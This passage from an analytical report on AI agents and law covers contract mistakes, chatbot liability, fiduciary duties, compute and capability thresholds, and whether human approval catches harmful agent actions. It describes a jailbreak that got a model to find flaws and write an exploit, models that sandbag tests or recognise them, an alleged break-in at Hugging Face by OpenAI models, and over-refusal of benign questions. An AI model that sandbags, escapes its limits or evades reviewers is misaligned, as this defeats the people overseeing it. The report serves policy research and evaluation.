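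Under UETA the order is the hotel's own act. Section 10 lets a person undo their own error, such as typing an extra zero, if the seller's program gave them no chance to correct it and they act promptly. The hotel can't use this rule because its program made the error. UETA leaves errors by electronic agents to the general law of mistake, unless one party ignored an agreed security procedure that would have caught the error.

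In most American states, a party can cancel a contract for a serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The mistaken party must not have taken on the risk. So the hotel's case depends largely on what the seller had reason to know. An order for 1,000 chairs should make the seller suspicious if the hotel has bought 10 every spring for five years, but it may not if the hotel belongs to a chain that is furnishing new buildings. The seller could also argue that the hotel took on the risk by giving an agent no spending limit.

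If a human employee had ordered the 1,000 chairs, they might have exceeded their authority. The seller could then generally hold the hotel to the order only if the hotel had given the seller reason to think the employee was authorized to place it. An innocent seller would often win whether the buyer was a person or a program. If it lost, it could usually claim compensation from the employee, but a program has no money to pay it.

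Article 8 of the Model Law would help the hotel if the seller should have noticed the error and the hotel had no reason to expect it. The second condition could become harder to meet as people learn more about agents. If the developer publishes a finding that its agent gets one order in 500 wrong, a hotel group that places 2,000 orders a year should expect about four mistakes. The seller could then use a warning meant to protect users as evidence that the group had reason to expect this kind of error. UNCITRAL accepts that information about a system's design may count, though not decisively if the user couldn't readily understand it.

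It is also unclear what an automated seller "should have known". Nobody at the company saw the order, although its database held five years of orders for 10 chairs. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining what a person knows when a program acts for them, but left the matter to judges.

### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

The leading judgment on this question, the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), concerns a failure on a cryptocurrency exchange. Quoine, which ran the exchange, had changed some passwords but forgotten to update the program that placed most of the orders there. The program lost access to outside prices, leaving few orders on the exchange. The platform then wrongly calculated that two customers could not repay their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

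That price came from the software of B2C2, a trading firm. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for the software to use when the market was empty. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The majority held that the trades were valid contracts and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing them. Both sides used deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The court therefore looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the price, and whether he set out to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to protect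 B2C2 from unexpected events, and the majority agreed. It also held that the customers were mistaken about how the platform would behave, not about a term of the contract.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances of the trades at the time, and would have let Quoine reverse them. The majority called a similar test artificial, because the traders had chosen a system in which nobody checks a trade before it goes through. The majority's approach makes automated trading more predictable, but it gives a firm a windfall from an error that any person would have spotted at once.

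*Quoine* is less helpful for language models, which can answer the same request differently each time. Such a model may offer a price that no programmer ever chose. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count then. A court could examine the firm's instructions to the model, but these may be no more specific than "get a good price".

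The hotel has a better argument than Quoine's customers had, because its agent got a term of the contract wrong. It would still need to prove more in Singapore than in most of the United States. There, the contract is void if the seller actually knew of the mistake, but if the seller merely should have known, the hotel must also show unconscionable conduct. The two cases can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a judge may infer actual knowledge from facts that would have been obvious to anyone.

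| Law | If the seller had no reason to notice | If the seller should have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| UETA and state contract law | The hotel normally pays | The hotel can usually cancel, unless it took on the risk |
| Model Law with article 8 | The hotel normally pays | The seller can't rely on the order if the hotel could not reasonably have expected it |
| Model Law without article 8 | National law decides, and the hotel usually pays | National law decides |
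| Singapore law after *Quoine* | The hotel normally pays | The hotel must also show unconscionable conduct |

### When a chatbot gives wrong information

A company may also have to pay for information its chatbot gives a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

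In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The adjudicator, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers didn't have to check one page against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

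Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on, though people often cite it as if the chatbot had made a contract. The decision therefore doesn't settle whether a chatbot can bind its company to a promise, and it is a small-claims decision that no court has to follow. Its main point is still widely accepted, and Article 10 of the Model Law similarly provides that a party isn't excused from breaking a rule just because it used an automated system.

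### What a fiduciary owes a client

A seller may pursue its own profit as long as it doesn't cheat. A fiduciary has stricter duties because the client depends on its judgement and usually can't check it. The duty of loyalty forbids a fiduciary to profit at the client's expense without informed consent, so an adviser who recommends a poor fund in return for a secret commission breaches it. The duty of care requires competent work that suits the client. An adviser would breach this duty by recommending the same fund after misreading the client's age.

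In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 places these duties on the adviser, which the Act defines as a "person", meaning a human being or a company. The firm behind an automated investment service, or robo-adviser, therefore registers, owes the duties and pays if it breaks them. Placing the duties on the software would achieve little, since a program has no assets to lose and no licence for a regulator to take away.

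The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates larger advisers, applies the ordinary rules to robo-advisers. In 2017, its staff advised these firms to explain how their algorithms manage money and what limits they have, ask clients enough questions to give suitable advice, and test and monitor the software. Every registered adviser must have written compliance policies, and SEC examiners can inspect its records. So this part of the law imposes some duties before anything goes wrong.

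Two enforcement cases show how the duties apply to software. In 2018 Wealthfront paid $250,000 to settle charges that included a false statement about its tax-saving service. It had told clients it monitored all their accounts for a kind of trade that can cancel the tax benefit. It didn't, and such trades occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled. In 2022 three Charles Schwab companies paid $187 million over a robo-adviser that kept part of each portfolio in cash. Schwab's own analysis had found that this would earn clients less under most market conditions, but an affiliated bank made money by lending the cash out. The firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. The charges against Schwab didn't depend on the software's intent, because the company had chosen the amount of cash and hadn't properly told clients why.

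In 2023 the SEC proposed going further by requiring firms to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or steers investors' behaviour, rather than just disclose them. The industry objected that the proposal covered far too much software, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025.

When a fiduciary uses a general-purpose model, strict duties can apply to that use without any change to the model. Legal Futures' *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* (2026) describes how an American lawyer, Zack Shapiro, uses Claude on company takeovers. On the evening before a deal was due to close, the buyer sent a letter demanding new terms, and within minutes Claude found that two of them contradicted statements the buyer had already confirmed. Shapiro owes his client loyalty and care, so he must answer for the work. A business owner who gave Claude the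 same letter at home would have no lawyer to hold responsible.

Courts may also treat a software company, rather than its software, as a legal agent. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday, which sells hiring software, had acted as the employers' agent.

### Should AI agents owe their users loyalty?

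Most companies that offer AI agents are not fiduciaries. Suppose you ask a shopping agent for a good washing machine. It finds one for $500 and an equally good one for $540. The seller of the $540 machine pays the agent's developer an 8% commission. If the agent buys the more expensive machine, you lose $40 and the developer gains about $43. Consumer law may forbid the developer from misleading you, but it doesn't generally require the developer to put your interests first.

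Several scholars think the law of agency can inform AI rules. Mark Riedl and Deven Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), find that computer scientists have worked hard on making an AI agent do what its user wants, but much less on loyalty and the agent's effects on third parties. Legal agents owe loyalty partly because instructions are never complete and the agent must fill the gaps. Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman, in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set out a design procedure for firms that already owe fiduciary duties. The designer studies the setting, identifies whom the system serves, works out their best interests, then builds and audits the system for loyalty and care. A legislature could extend such duties to any company whose AI agent spends a user's money or makes commitments for them.

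Critics reply that loyalty means setting one's own interests aside, and a program has none. This is a good reason not to place the duty on the program, but it doesn't defeat the proposal, because the developer and the deployer do have interests, such as the commission on the washing machine. The objection does limit what loyalty can cover. If the agent buys a bad machine because it misread a review, nobody profited from the mistake, so the user's complaint is about care rather than loyalty.

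A user's interest is also hard to define. An investment adviser can ask about income, age and tolerance for risk, and the answers narrow the task. Someone who tells a general-purpose agent to "sort out my holiday" may care about price, rest, climate and visiting family, and may not know how to rank them. Users also give instructions that harm them, such as to place another bet late at night. A duty to find the best outcome would leave courts to guess what that outcome was, and might encourage developers to overrule users for their own good. A narrower duty, such as a ban on taking undisclosed payments from sellers, would work better because it doesn't require anyone to define the best outcome for the user.

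The developer's conflicts of interest are harder to resolve. One company's model may act for both the buyer and the seller, which a human agent can't normally do without the consent of both. Lina Khan and David Pozen made a related argument about proposals to impose fiduciary duties on social media companies. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they argued that directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, so a firm that makes its money from users' attention can't easily put users first. Supporters can answer that fiduciary duties exist because of such conflicts. But fiduciary law allows many conflicts if the client gives informed consent, and a developer could bury that consent in terms nobody reads.

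Even a clear duty needs enforcement. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt doubts that the usual remedies for disloyal agents (incentives, monitoring and penalties) will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions that people can't interpret. The threat of dismissal doesn't deter a program. Penalties can still influence the company that runs it, but only if someone can detect the disloyalty, and a user who pays $40 too much for a washing machine will probably never find out.

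### Laws that keep AI out of a role

Some legislatures address legal role by barring AI systems from holding one. Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would also stop an AI system from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager, and would make owners and users responsible for the harm it causes. The bill lapses at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it first.

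Such a bar often changes little for directors. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, already requires every director to be a human being. The bar would matter more for officers and for managers of limited liability companies, where the rules are looser. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued that someone could set up such a company, write an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave the company. The program would then control a legal person without being one itself. A ban on appointing an AI system as manager might miss this arrangement, because nobody has appointed the program to a position.

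A ban on titles also doesn't stop a human director from approving whatever a model recommends. Illinois took a more practical approach to mental health care in 2025, when it prohibited the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions but allowed licensed professionals to use it for administrative work and some other support. The rule applies to the work rather than the title, although someone must still decide when a chatbot that offers emotional support is providing therapy.

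### Before release and outside the relationship

Contract and fiduciary law work best once something has gone wrong between people who dealt with each other. A judge can compare the hotel's instructions with its agent's order, examine what the seller knew, and draw on centuries of cases to decide who bears the loss. The law is less useful to a developer deciding whether a new model is safe to release, because the model has no legal role yet. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event can no longer manage risk once AI acts autonomously.

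Businesses can prepare for some of these problems by contract, such as by requiring a person to confirm any order above $5,000. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for automated deals, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute has not adopted them. In 2025 the institute did adopt model rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. Terms like these help parties who know they are dealing with each other. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. They propose a register that ties each agent to a legal person. They are promoting their own design, but the gap they describe is real, because a right against "the user" is little use to a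 seller who can't find the user.

These rules protect outsiders least. An agent might book tables at six restaurants for its user and cancel five an hour before dinner. It has served its user loyally, and the restaurants may be able to charge a cancellation fee, but the diners who couldn't get a table have no contract with anyone and are nobody's client. A stranger whom an agent harms more seriously must usually turn to negligence or product liability law, and may struggle to prove who was careless. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

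OpenAI's models were not making a contract or acting for a client when they broke into Hugging Face. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over that incident and other alleged cyberattacks. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about its safety work. The allegation of danger concerns what the models could do and how the company contained them, regardless of any legal role they might later have had.

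## Do training compute and test scores track dangerous ability?

Regulators who want to act before a model has any legal role can count the operations used to train it or test it directly. Both measures track general ability fairly well, and most of the dispute about capability triggers is over how well general ability predicts danger.

### What training compute predicts

Some of the best evidence that training compute tracks test scores comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI development. Many companies don't publish how much compute they used, so Epoch estimates it from scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. To check the method, Epoch set aside models whose compute it knew and estimated the figure from their scores alone. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The models' actual compute varied by a factor of more than 50,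 so the error is small enough to show that compute and scores rise together.

The same error matters more when a law draws a sharp line. Training Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took about 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but Epoch's method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 from its test scores, which is above it. Epoch also made the task easier by using only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 and by leaving out "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The close match therefore holds among similar models from one period, but a law has to work for longer.

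Better training methods are the main reason why the match weakens over time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho estimates how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same ability. Ho's best guess is ten times less, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. If g is the yearly gain, an ability that takes C operations today will take C / g^t operations after t years. Take the ability that a developer can get today from a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American state laws. After two years at Ho's rate, it would take:

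10^26 / 10^2 = 10^24 FLOP

A developer could then match a model trained today with threshold-level compute while using only 1% of that compute, and the training run would fall below both the state laws' threshold and the EU's. The run would cost about $700,000 at the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used.

Nobody knows the rate well. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", partly because companies disclose so little about their training. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at only 1.6 times a year, but it holds training data and model size fixed, and Ho thinks better data may explain most of the progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher estimate by tracking the model that reached each score with the least training compute. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit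 that has long warned about advanced AI.

| Yearly gain | Whose estimate | Compute needed in two years for what 10^26 buys today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 times | Ho, low end | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 10 times | Ho, best guess | 10^24 |
| 50 times | Ho, high end | 4 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | MIRI | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Whether the EU's threshold would still cover the model depends on which estimate is used. It would in the top two rows, but in the bottom two, a training run costing less than $30,000 at 2024 prices would produce the model.

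Small developers may gain less than these figures suggest, because some improvements help more as training runs grow. Ho describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that past gains would have looked much smaller if developers hadn't kept adding compute. A laboratory limited to 10^24 operations would then get less from each new idea than one that can run 10^26, which is a point in favour of compute thresholds. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the American threshold, and the pattern may not hold at that scale.

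### Distillation and effort spent when answering

A small developer can also save compute through distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" so that the student doesn't have to learn everything from raw data. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute. If that ratio held for a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the student would need 6 × 10^24, which is below both the American and the European thresholds. DistilBERT is a small, old model, so the ratio may be quite different today. The AI Act would also count the compute used to produce the teacher's outputs toward the student's total, which could push some students back over its threshold.

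Defenders of thresholds can reply that the rule still covers the developer who trained the teacher, and that a regulator could require that developer to watch for customers who collect answers on a huge scale. This works only while the teacher stays on its developer's servers, because nobody can monitor what people do with a model they have downloaded.

Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. Some of this improvement came from later training, which the AI Act and California's SB 53 count. But a developer can shift its spending in ways that lower its total training compute. An analysis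 listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later training of a smaller model. Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse this, so training compute still matters.

A user who pays for more effort on each answer may get more out of a model without changing its training compute. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached the top score while averaging 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. At that price, 10,000 tasks would cost about $265,000, which gives some protection against petty misuse but wouldn't stop a government that needs only one way into a power grid.

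Gains in training efficiency are different from the fall in the price of using AI, though people often confuse the two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper chips, the paper attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms. That figure comes from the cost of running models, so it can't replace Ho's estimate for training. If a company halved its prices, its model would still be on the same side of the 10^26 threshold. Price matters because it determines how many people can afford to use a dangerous ability once a model has it.

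### How many models cross the thresholds

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with more than 10^25 operations, and it could not rule out another 22. Two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, though Epoch marked the Opus figure as speculative. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. A regulator can demand the actual figure from a developer, but an outsider checking compliance usually has to rely on a rough estimate.

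The number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP should grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, plausibly between 10 and 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The real totals could be higher, because Epoch counts only notable models that the public knows about and treats all versions built on one training run as a single model.

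Epoch concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many more models or keep raising the compute threshold, while better training methods are a reason to lower it. No fixed threshold can meet both needs for long, so a legislature that writes one into a statute has to choose between examining too many models and missing some that matter.

Heim and Koessler would use training compute only as a first filter, so later tests can clear the harmless models it catches. A dangerous model below the compute threshold would still be missed, because it would never be tested.

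For those models, supporters have to rely on timing. A new ability will often appear first in one of the largest models, where a threshold can catch it, and spread to smaller ones later. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scores about the same in cybersecurity as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. If regulators examine the closed models as soon as they appear, governments and software companies get roughly half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar ability. That is useful, though hospitals and water companies often take longer than that to repair their software.

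### What a test score shows

Testing a model avoids having to guess its abilities from its training compute. If a model can break into a server, it doesn't matter how many operations its developer used to train it.

But benchmarks quickly become less useful. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Its makers reported a best score of 8% in early 2025. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives 53% for Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. By November, Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 was allowed to use tools, so the comparison isn't exact, but in under two years the exam has lost much of its power to separate the leading models. The same can happen to tests of a particular danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity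 benchmark.

Near-perfect test scores are less of a problem for a legal trigger than for researchers. If a regulator sets the line at 60% on a hacking test, a model that scores 100% is over it, and the regulator doesn't need to know by how much. They become a problem when a law compares models with one another, as the EU does by defining high-impact capabilities in terms of the most advanced models. Once five models score 99%, the test can't show which is the most advanced.

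Models with nearly equal overall scores can also have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. A regulator worried about hacking would learn little from the overall ranking.

The gap can be wider on real work. Epoch gave leading models tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October. Hong (2026) then tested their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two roughly tied on Epoch's index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged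 65% on the work tasks and Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard. The tasks are few and don't involve weapons or hacking, so they can't show which model is more dangerous. But they show that a rule based on an overall index could treat two models as equals when one is much better at a long piece of work.

Hong and colleagues say part of the gap arises because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the test. Some benchmarks are also badly made. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it verified one, graded three as flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

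### Why a low score proves little

A fair test gives a lower bound on ability. If a model breaks into a practice network during a test, it can do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the request badly, given it poor tools or stopped too soon. The number of attempts alone can decide the result. Suppose a model finds a way in on 1% of its attempts. The chance that a tester who tries 20 times sees no success is

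0.99^20 ≈ 82%

while an attacker who tries 500 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Hacking suits this kind of persistence because the attacker can see at once whether an attempt worked. A regulator who uses test scores as a trigger should therefore fix the number of attempts and the computing allowed for each, and set both closer to what a determined attacker could afford than to what is convenient in a laboratory.

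A test score is no longer a lower bound on a model's ability if the model has seen the answers, because it may pass from memory and fail on a new problem. Benchmark results can therefore overstate how useful a model is at work and still understate what an attacker could get out of it.

Test scores can also mislead because some models can recognise a test from its artificial setting and behave differently in it. Some may perform below their ability because of something they learned in training or because a developer wanted a lower score. Testers can make tests more realistic, look for unexplained gaps between related tasks, and train the model further on the task to see whether hidden ability appears. None of these methods can prove that a model is incapable, so a low score is weak grounds for exempting a model that is otherwise very able.

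Safeguards lower scores too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam because its safeguards misclassified them as dangerous. When Anthropic's weaker Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions instead, Fable still ranked at or near the top of the tests. Its standing dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures. A regulator can measure the model's full ability only if the developer provides a version that doesn't refuse.

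Supporters of capability triggers accept many of these points and conclude that regulators should test for dangerous abilities directly. With a hacking test, regulators don't have to infer ability from training compute and loss, though they still have to infer risk from ability. The test can also use software that real companies run, and an overall index can't substitute for that. Executive Order 14409 takes this approach for cyber abilities.

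Even a direct test omits some of the obstacles to causing harm. A practice network may have no staff watching it, so a model that breaks into one might still fail against a defended bank. A biology test can show that a model gives good advice about a failed experiment, but someone who wants to cause an epidemic also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. To find out how much the advice helps, researchers would have to ask two groups of people to do harmless versions of the work, one with the model and one without, and compare their results. Such trials are slow, and the model being tested may be out of date by the time they end.

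### One model sold as two products

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with a legitimate purpose in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Both products therefore fall on the same side of any training compute threshold. If they were tested for hacking ability as sold, Mythos could score above a regulatory threshold while Fable scored below it.

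The US government faced this question with the previous versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and applied its June 2026 export controls to both. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic shut off both for all customers to comply.

The apparent reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, to produce an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It said that no safeguard in the industry can stop every jailbreak, so applying the same standard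 across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

The two sides were judging different things. If Fable is Mythos with safeguards, any jailbreak could give access to Mythos's abilities, so the government had reason to treat the two models alike. Anthropic was looking at what the jailbreak had actually released, which by its account was nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that view, but the distinction is sound, because a jailbreak adds to the danger only if it releases an ability that isn't already available.

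The government lifted the order on 30 June. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, had already returned to selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable returned to the public with a new classifier, a small separate AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests than before. At a 99% block rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. But repeated attempts also give the company more chances to notice and ban the attacker, and Anthropic expected whatever got through to be too vague to be much help.

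Whether a rule should treat the two products alike depends on the duty. A thief who copied the trained parameters would get the same model from either product and could leave the classifier behind. Duties to secure the parameters and to test the model without its safeguards should therefore apply once, to both products. Rules on who may use a product can differ. A regulator could ask how well Fable's safeguards hold up, because anyone can use it, and how carefully Anthropic checks the organisations that apply for Mythos. In the AI Act's terms, the model's ability would decide whether it is covered, and each system's safeguards and permissions would decide its provider's duties.

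This approach would also preserve the incentive to build safeguards. A developer would get no legal credit for the classifier if a rule gave Fable and Mythos identical duties. Exempting Fable altogether would let the developer escape the security duties by adding a classifier, even though a thief could take the model without it.

### Whether scores predict harm

Most of the evidence so far relates one measure of ability to another. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to test whether compute and test scores predict something outside the tests, using models and tasks that played no part in designing those tests. They could record each new model's training compute, overall index score and hacking score before release. Months later, skilled testers could give the same models new targets, such as software that didn't exist when the first tests were written, and the researchers could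 check which of the early measurements had predicted the results. Epoch's work tasks are a small step in this direction. Two models that the index predicted would tie on those tasks finished 17 points apart, though one pair of models can't show how often that happens.

Predicting harm itself is much harder because catastrophes are rare. Suppose that 30 models pass 10^26 operations and none causes a catastrophe in its first year. By a standard statistical calculation, that record would still be consistent with a yearly risk of almost 10% per model. Safeguards can also hide the link between ability and harm. A very able model that only vetted companies can use may do no damage, while a weaker one with no safeguards does a lot, and a simple comparison would then suggest that ability makes models safer. Researchers would have to compare models with similar safeguards and users, and count failed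 attacks and near misses as well as disasters. Companies would have to report these incidents, and few have a reason to unless the law requires it.

If the results show that hacking scores predict success against new targets and that training compute doesn't improve the prediction, regulators could use compute only to decide which models to test. If neither scores nor compute predict much, supporters of a capability trigger would have to argue that the possible damage is large enough to justify a rule that may often pick out the wrong models.

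## Does human approval lower the risk?

The case for an autonomy trigger assumes that a person who must approve an action will notice a bad one and stop it. If people rarely do, a law that treats supervised systems as safer is relying on a poor proxy. A simple formula shows how much depends on the reviewer:

R = N × h × (1 − c)

R is the number of harmful actions that get through in a day, N is the number of actions the agent proposes that day, h is the share that are harmful, and c is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches. For example, an agent might propose 500 actions a day, 1% of them harmful.

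| Reviewer | Harmful actions caught per day | Harmful actions that get through per day | Per year of 250 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 1,250 |
| Hurried (catches 20%) | 1 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Attentive (catches 60%) | 3 | 2 | 500 |

An attentive reviewer prevents most of the harm, while a hurried one prevents a fifth of it. At one minute per action, the attentive reviewer needs more than eight hours to review 500 actions and can do no other work. At eight seconds per action, the hurried reviewer needs a little over an hour. Many employers will prefer the hurried review, and both kinds satisfy a law that only requires approval.

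### People checking automated advice

In the best-known review of the evidence, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, that give people a role in overseeing government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these policies with research on how people behave when a computer advises them, and concluded that the vast majority of this research suggests people can't oversee algorithms reliably.

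One reason human approval can fail to lower the risk is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine and check less carefully. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems are supposed to stay aware of this tendency, but studies that Green cites found that it persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the output. Explaining the software's reasoning doesn't reliably help either, and can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

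People also overrule software when it is right. American judges often overrule software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, and many do so to detain people it recommended releasing. Several studies found that judges were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. A reviewer's catch rate leaves out wrongful reversals because it counts only the errors that the reviewer corrects. Suppose software gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a reviewer reverses 15 of those along with 45 decisions that were right. The reviewer has caught 30% of the errors, but the number of wrong decisions has risen from 50 to 80.

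Some evidence is more favourable. Staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. Green also accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate than they would be without it. But people are bad at judging when to depart from the advice, and an approval rule relies on that judgement.

An AI's mistakes can mislead even experts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

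Most of this research concerns predictions and diagnoses, where the reviewer may have no better way than the software to know the right answer. An agent's actions can be easier to judge. For example, a reviewer can tell from reading a command that it will delete the customer database. Approval might therefore work better for agents than for risk scores.

### People approving an agent's actions

Two experiments from August 2026 tested whether human approval lowers the risk and got very different results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve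 every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, close to the rate for the attentive reviewer in the table, and spent about eight seconds on each action.

That figure includes an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people in the group allowed and many users might welcome. The supervisors blocked the other six actions about 68% of the time. They let through roughly one in three, even though they had plain-language descriptions that included the amount, recipient or data involved.

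The other experiment concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks and approved the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would never run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the example of 500 actions a day, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions would let through about 4.3 of the 5.

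Differences between the two studies probably explain much of the gap. Yan's participants met an unwanted action every two or three requests, so they had good reason to keep looking, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's test was also short and used everyday language. Real work is more like Anthropic's test, with long runs of harmless requests. But Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which may have made them more careless than a programmer with a real database.

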